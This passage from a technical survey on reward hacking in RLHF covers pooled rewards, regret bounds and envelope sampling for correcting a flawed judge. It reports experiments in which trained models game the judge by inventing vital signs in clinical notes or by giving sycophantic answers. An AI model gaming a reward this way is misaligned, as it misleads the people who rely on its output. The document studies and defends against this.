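π(y|x) ∝ Π_i π_i(y|x)^(a_i) · exp( Σ_j r_j(x, y)/β_j )

If the powers a_i sum to one, this distribution maximises the sum of the average rewards, each divided by its β_j, minus a weighted sum of the distribution's KL divergences from the models. With one model and one reward, it is the usual reward-weighted distribution.

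Pooling helps if some model gives the overrated response a low probability. Suppose a second reference model writes D once in 10,000 responses and keeps A, B and C in their usual proportions. With equal powers, D's share of the target at β = 1 falls from 42% to 6.6%. The same would happen if D were an excellent answer that the second model rarely wrote, because the formula contains no information about which model's probability for D is better.

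In a sum of several rewards, the one with the largest spread dominates the exponent. Balashankar and colleagues note that weighted sums are known to lead to hacking of the dominant reward. Calibrating each reward first puts them on one scale, but choosing the weights still takes judgment. The sycophancy penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived fits the formula as a second, negative reward for agreement.

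Sampling from a pooled target is no easier than sampling from the ordinary one, and it takes the same methods.

### Correcting the judge before training

True labels can be used to repair the reward itself, as well as to choose a setting. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a procedure that collects true labels on n responses, uses them to revise the judge, and then trains on the revised judge. They choose which responses to label with envelope sampling, which draws responses that might become common under some plausible correction of the judge. Ordinary samples from the reference model rarely include the mistakes that training will exploit.

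#### A bound on the loss

Let r̃ denote the revised reward, and let π_r̃ and π_v denote the targets of the revised and true rewards. The regret is how far π_r̃ falls short of π_v on the KL-penalised objective with the true reward. It equals β · KL(π_r̃ ‖ π_v), by the identity for J(π).

To bound this, they move the reward in a straight line from r̃ at t = 0 to v at t = 1, with target π_t along the way. The KL then becomes an average over the path:

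KL(π_r̃ ‖ π_v) = (1/β²) ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_π_t(v − r̃) dt

Let ρ be the distribution that supplies the responses to label, and let C be the coverage factor, the largest value that π_t(y)/ρ(y) takes for any response at any point on the path. Each variance in the integral is at most C times the variance under ρ, and the integral of 1 − t is one half, so

regret ≤ (C/2β) · Var_ρ(v − r̃)

The variance is the error left after the judge's revision, measured on the labelled distribution. In the toy case with an unrevised judge, the variance on reference responses is only 0.25, but C is 41.6 because D is 41.6 times as common under the target as under the reference model. The bound is therefore 5.2, and the actual regret is 1.55.

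#### The envelope distribution

A better ρ would have a smaller C, but C depends on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that v and r̃ both lie in a set of rewards close to the original judge r. For each response, they take the highest probability it has under the target of any reward in the set. Dividing these maxima by their sum gives the envelope distribution. A theorem that Shtarkov proved in 1987 for data compression implies that no other ρ has a smaller worst-case C.

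Their set contains every reward r + u whose correction u has a standard deviation of at most M under π_r, the target for the unrevised judge, and a range of at most S. With s = π_r(y), the envelope is

ρ*(y) ∝ s / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−σ(s)/β) ), where σ(s) = min{ M/√(s(1 − s)), S }

The formula uses only the response's probability under a model already trained on the judge. The envelope gives rare responses more weight than that model does, by a factor of at most exp(S/β).

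The simpler way to draw from it is to sample from the judge-trained model and accept each response with probability proportional to ρ*(y)/s. When exp(S/β) is large, this can reject nearly every response, so the alternative is to train another model with a bonus reward for responses to which the judge-trained model assigns low probability.

In the toy case with β = 1, S = 5 and M large enough not to matter, the envelope gives each of the four responses a probability of about 25%. Ten responses sampled from it for labeling include D 95% of the time, compared with 10% for ten reference samples. Correcting D's score then raises mean true reward from 0.60 to 1.03. But sampling the envelope takes about 38 draws per accepted response, and ten plain samples from the judge-trained target would include D more than 99% of the time.

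#### Rare bad outputs

The clearest theoretical case has one good output and K bad ones, which together have a small probability ε under the reference model. The judge overrates every bad output, and each label corrects the judge's score only for the output labelled. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small β, correcting all these scores takes on the order of K·log K labels on outputs sampled from the envelope, and that no labelling distribution can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Sampling from the reference model instead takes about 1/ε times as many labels.

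For example, if K = 100 and ε = 1%, then with 95% confidence, about 1,500 envelope labels are enough to correct every bad output, while 7,100 reference labels leave at least 12 uncorrected. If the judge scores bad outputs 5 points above the good one and β = 1, those 12 alone would make up about 15% of the trained model's responses.

Free text differs from this model because a labeller will almost never see the same response twice, so correction depends on generalising from one example to others. The envelope also doesn't distinguish harmless rare responses from harmful ones. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated equally, 16 envelope labels removed most of the regret when there was one good output, but did not reduce it when there were 13.

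#### Clinical notes

In the clinical experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. For one of the envelope's notes, the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the note gave invented figures for blood pressure (120/80), heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. The original judge gave it full marks, while GPT-5.6 Terra labelled its quality 0.5. After seeing the envelope's notes, Sol wrote a rule that any fabricated set of numerical vital signs scores zero, whereas after seeing ordinary notes it wrote a milder warning against inventing them.

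Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained on pairs of notes ranked by the revised judge, using DPO. After 128 updates, the model trained with the envelope's labels had a quality of 0.658 and invented three or more vital signs in 1.0% of notes, compared with 0.563 and 19.8% for ordinary labels. An appendix adds a third option, labelling plain samples from the model trained on the original judge. These are the results after 64 updates:

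| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, of 192 | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 29 | 6.72 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.62 |
| Judge-trained model | 0.680 | 1 | 3.56 |

The plain samples did at least as well as the envelope. The difference in quality was within the margin of error, but the plain samples had fewer unsupported claims, a statistically significant difference. Over three runs, both methods chose the same 17 of 24 notes. The experiment therefore supports training once on the flawed judge and labelling the resulting model's outputs, which resembles the established practice of collecting new human feedback on each version of a model. It doesn't show a benefit from the envelope's extra weight on rare responses.

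An earlier run with other models found a difference in the same direction on the main comparison. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 22.1% under the original judge. It was 17.4% with ordinary labels and 0.2% with envelope labels. This was a single run, and Claude Opus 4.8 both rated the notes and revised the judge. No physicians rated notes in either version.

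#### Sycophancy

The trivia experiment isolates the choice of labels, because the target is exact and each label replaces the judge's score with the true one. There were 58 questions with two answers each. At β = 0.25, where the unrevised judge leads to 37.7% wrong answers, the results were:

| Source of labels | Wrong answers after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
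| Original model | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Judge-trained target | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The envelope performs best here, and the original model's samples are nearly useless because 97% of them are already correct and need no repair. In practice, a developer with only 116 possible answers would label each one directly, so the experiment measures how well each method searches, in a much easier setting than free text.

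The envelope's advantage is largest when the judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts. The judge-trained model then concentrates on the most overrated output, so its samples rarely include the others. In a simulation of this kind, regret was about 4.0 before any correction. Labeling samples from the judge-trained model left it above 3.4, while labeling 64 samples from the envelope brought it below 0.2. But with five outputs and β = 0.5, drawing the envelope samples by rejection would take about 13 million proposals for each one accepted. Training with the bonus avoided this problem in the small simulations, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have not yet demonstrated it at scale for language models.

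#### Is the true reward near the judge?

The guarantee assumes that the true reward lies in the set around the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge typically can't be verified. The assumption holds automatically in the clinical experiment because both scores run from 0 to 1, so they can't differ by more than the chosen M = 1 and S ≥ 2 allow. But the set is so wide that the guarantee would be empty unless the revised judge were almost perfect. With β = 0.1 in the envelope formula and S chosen so that about 80% of samples are accepted, the coverage factor is at least 0.8 · exp(20), about 390 million.

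A narrower set of rewards gives a stronger guarantee but may exclude the true reward. Excluding it does little harm to the sampling of overrated responses, because the judge-trained model already produces them often, but underrated responses may be missed. Suppose response D deserves 5 points and the judge gives it −5. At β = 1, the judge-trained target almost never produces D. An envelope with S = 5 includes it in only 0.16% of samples, less than the reference model's 1%, while an envelope with S = 10, the true size of the error, includes it in 12%. A developer who underestimates the judge's errors may therefore never label the good responses that the judge rejects.

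### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Larger β or early stopping | True labels, preferably on the trained model's responses | All of them, at reduced strength, and true reward is reduced too |
| Clipping | A cap, chosen with true labels | Errors below the cap; excellent responses lose their lead |
| Calibration to ranks | Scored reference responses for each prompt | Wrong rankings, which still dominate at small β |
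| Soft best-of-N | Several generations per answer, and a choice of n and β | Large score gaps, unless calibrated first |
| Average of reward models | Several reward models with independent errors | Shared errors, and extreme scores from one member |
| Minimum of reward models | Several reward models | Errors on which all members overrate; good responses that one underrates |
| Pooled models and rewards | Other models or rewards, and weights for each | Responses that every part of the pool overrates |
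| Labels on the judge-trained model | A trial training run, true labels and a way to revise the judge | Underrated responses, and lesser errors hidden behind the largest |
| Envelope sampling | The same, plus response probabilities and a guess at the size of the judge's errors | Errors larger than the guess, especially underrating, and errors that the revision fails to generalise |
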